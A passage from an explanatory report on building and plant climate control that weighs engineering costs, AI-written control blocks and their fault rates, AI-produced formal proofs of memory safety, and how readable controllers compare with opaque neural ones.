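If a large plant spends $1 million a year on electricity for cooling and a new controller saves 10%, which is within the range of the Trane trial, the first year's saving would pay for 100 engineer-days. A large plant would need a more complicated model than a house, but a few extra days of expert work would hardly affect the decision. The objection is strongest for owners of many small buildings that differ too much to share a model.

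Maintenance may be a bigger problem for large plants. Someone has to refit the equations when a heat exchanger fouls or a contractor replaces a pump. A controller that adjusts itself every night avoids some of this work, but the negative solar area shows that someone still has to check what it has learned.

### Modules and proofs written by AI

Language models could reduce the labour. Wan and colleagues had them write five control blocks, and 83% of the attempts in the final test succeeded. Three blocks worked in every attempt, but the cooling-tower fan control failed in three of six, and the block that sends requests to the chiller plant failed in two of six. A buyer should therefore ask for the pass rate of each type of control block, because the average doesn't show which types are difficult.

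Some faults were easy to catch. For example, the AI mixed components from two versions of a software library, and the code would not compile. Reversed control actions were more dangerous, because code that closes a damper when it should open it can still compile and run normally. Engineers can find this fault by raising the measured pressure in a short simulation and checking which way the damper moves.

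The AI also sometimes built a function from many basic blocks where a human expert had used a few standard ones. The result did the same job but gave reviewers more to read, so AI-written code is not always easy to audit, even when every line is visible.

Wan and colleagues calculate their time saving from a baseline of 10–20 hours per block, but their two experts estimated that they would need only 6–8 and 8–12 hours to write a comparable block from scratch. At the midpoint of each range, the 4–6 hours needed with AI would save one expert about 29% of the time and the other 50%. The tests used models from mid-2025, so current ones may save more.

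AI can now also prove properties of software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs previously took experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines and a computer checks them. They show that memory errors cannot crash test programs built from the libraries on any input of up to 64 MB. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing missed.

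These proofs could make control systems more secure by ruling out memory overflows, which an intruder can sometimes trigger with a malformed message to take over a device. The proofs cover only code compiled for RISC-V processors, so a plant with different hardware would need new ones. The method does not require a readable controller, so it could also be applied to the software that runs a neural network, which can have memory errors too.

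A proof of memory safety does not show that a controller chooses good setpoints. Engineers could try to prove that too, but they would first have to specify what the controller must do and how the plant responds. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing specifications has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that verified systems can still have bugs.

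Suppose engineers prove that a program will always remove 500 kW of heat from the servers. Their model of the heat exchanger transfers 100 kW for each degree of temperature difference, so the program maintains a difference of 5°C. If scale has reduced the real figure to 80 kW per degree, the plant removes only 400 kW and the servers overheat. The proof is still correct, but only for a heat exchanger without that scale. A falsified thermometer reading could also cause overheating despite the proof, because the program would maintain the wrong temperature difference.

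### What nobody has timed

The table collects the main measurements. Cells are blank where the study did not report a comparable figure. The office figures are for electricity prices that changed every hour.

| Controller or model | Energy or cost | Comfort | Engineering time | Computing time | What engineers can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC in the Indiana house | 18% saving | 10% predicted dissatisfied | 9 days (estimate) | | The heat equation, but not the prediction of heat from sun and people |
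| RL in the Indiana house | 21% saving | 14% predicted dissatisfied | 6 days (estimate) | | The heat equation and cost weights |
| Frozen specialists in simulated cars | | | | Over 0.5 seconds per decision | Each specialist's share, but not its reasons |
| MPC in the simulated office | 3.5% above the optimum | Included in cost | | 1.7 seconds per decision | The building model and objective |
| Differentiable control in the simulated office | 3.4% above the optimum | Included in cost | | 69 minutes of training, then 3 milliseconds per decision | The building model, but not the policy |
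| BESTOpt's house models | | | | Under 5 minutes of training | The modules' connections, but not the networks inside |
| Control blocks written by AI | | | 4–6 hours per block | | All the code |

The last column describes what people can read, not how quickly they understood it. None of these studies timed an audit or compared how long engineers took to diagnose the same fault in a readable controller and an opaque one. The results for the air-handling trees, which used 3% more electricity than a neural network, also suggest that readable controllers can perform nearly as well as opaque ones. Whether they save time after something goes wrong is still open to debate.

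A few figures bear on how long faults take to fix, but none directly compares the two kinds of controller. Each interruption to the RL controller in Indiana took between half a day and two days of work to resolve, but Mulayim and colleagues give no matching figure for MPC, and the faults lay in connections and measurements, not in the controller's decisions. Wan and colleagues estimated repair times for faulty blocks, but there is no equivalent figure for an opaque controller. The review by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cites a monitoring tool that cut the time needed to find and fix heating and cooling faults by 35%. The tool combined building plans with live sensor data and did not explain a controller, so better information about the plant may speed up diagnosis even if the controller stays opaque.

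The negative solar area, which makes the controller predict that sunshine will cool the house, would be a good test case. Researchers could give one group of engineers the controller with its named parameters and another group a neural network trained to make the same error, then measure how long each group takes to find the error.
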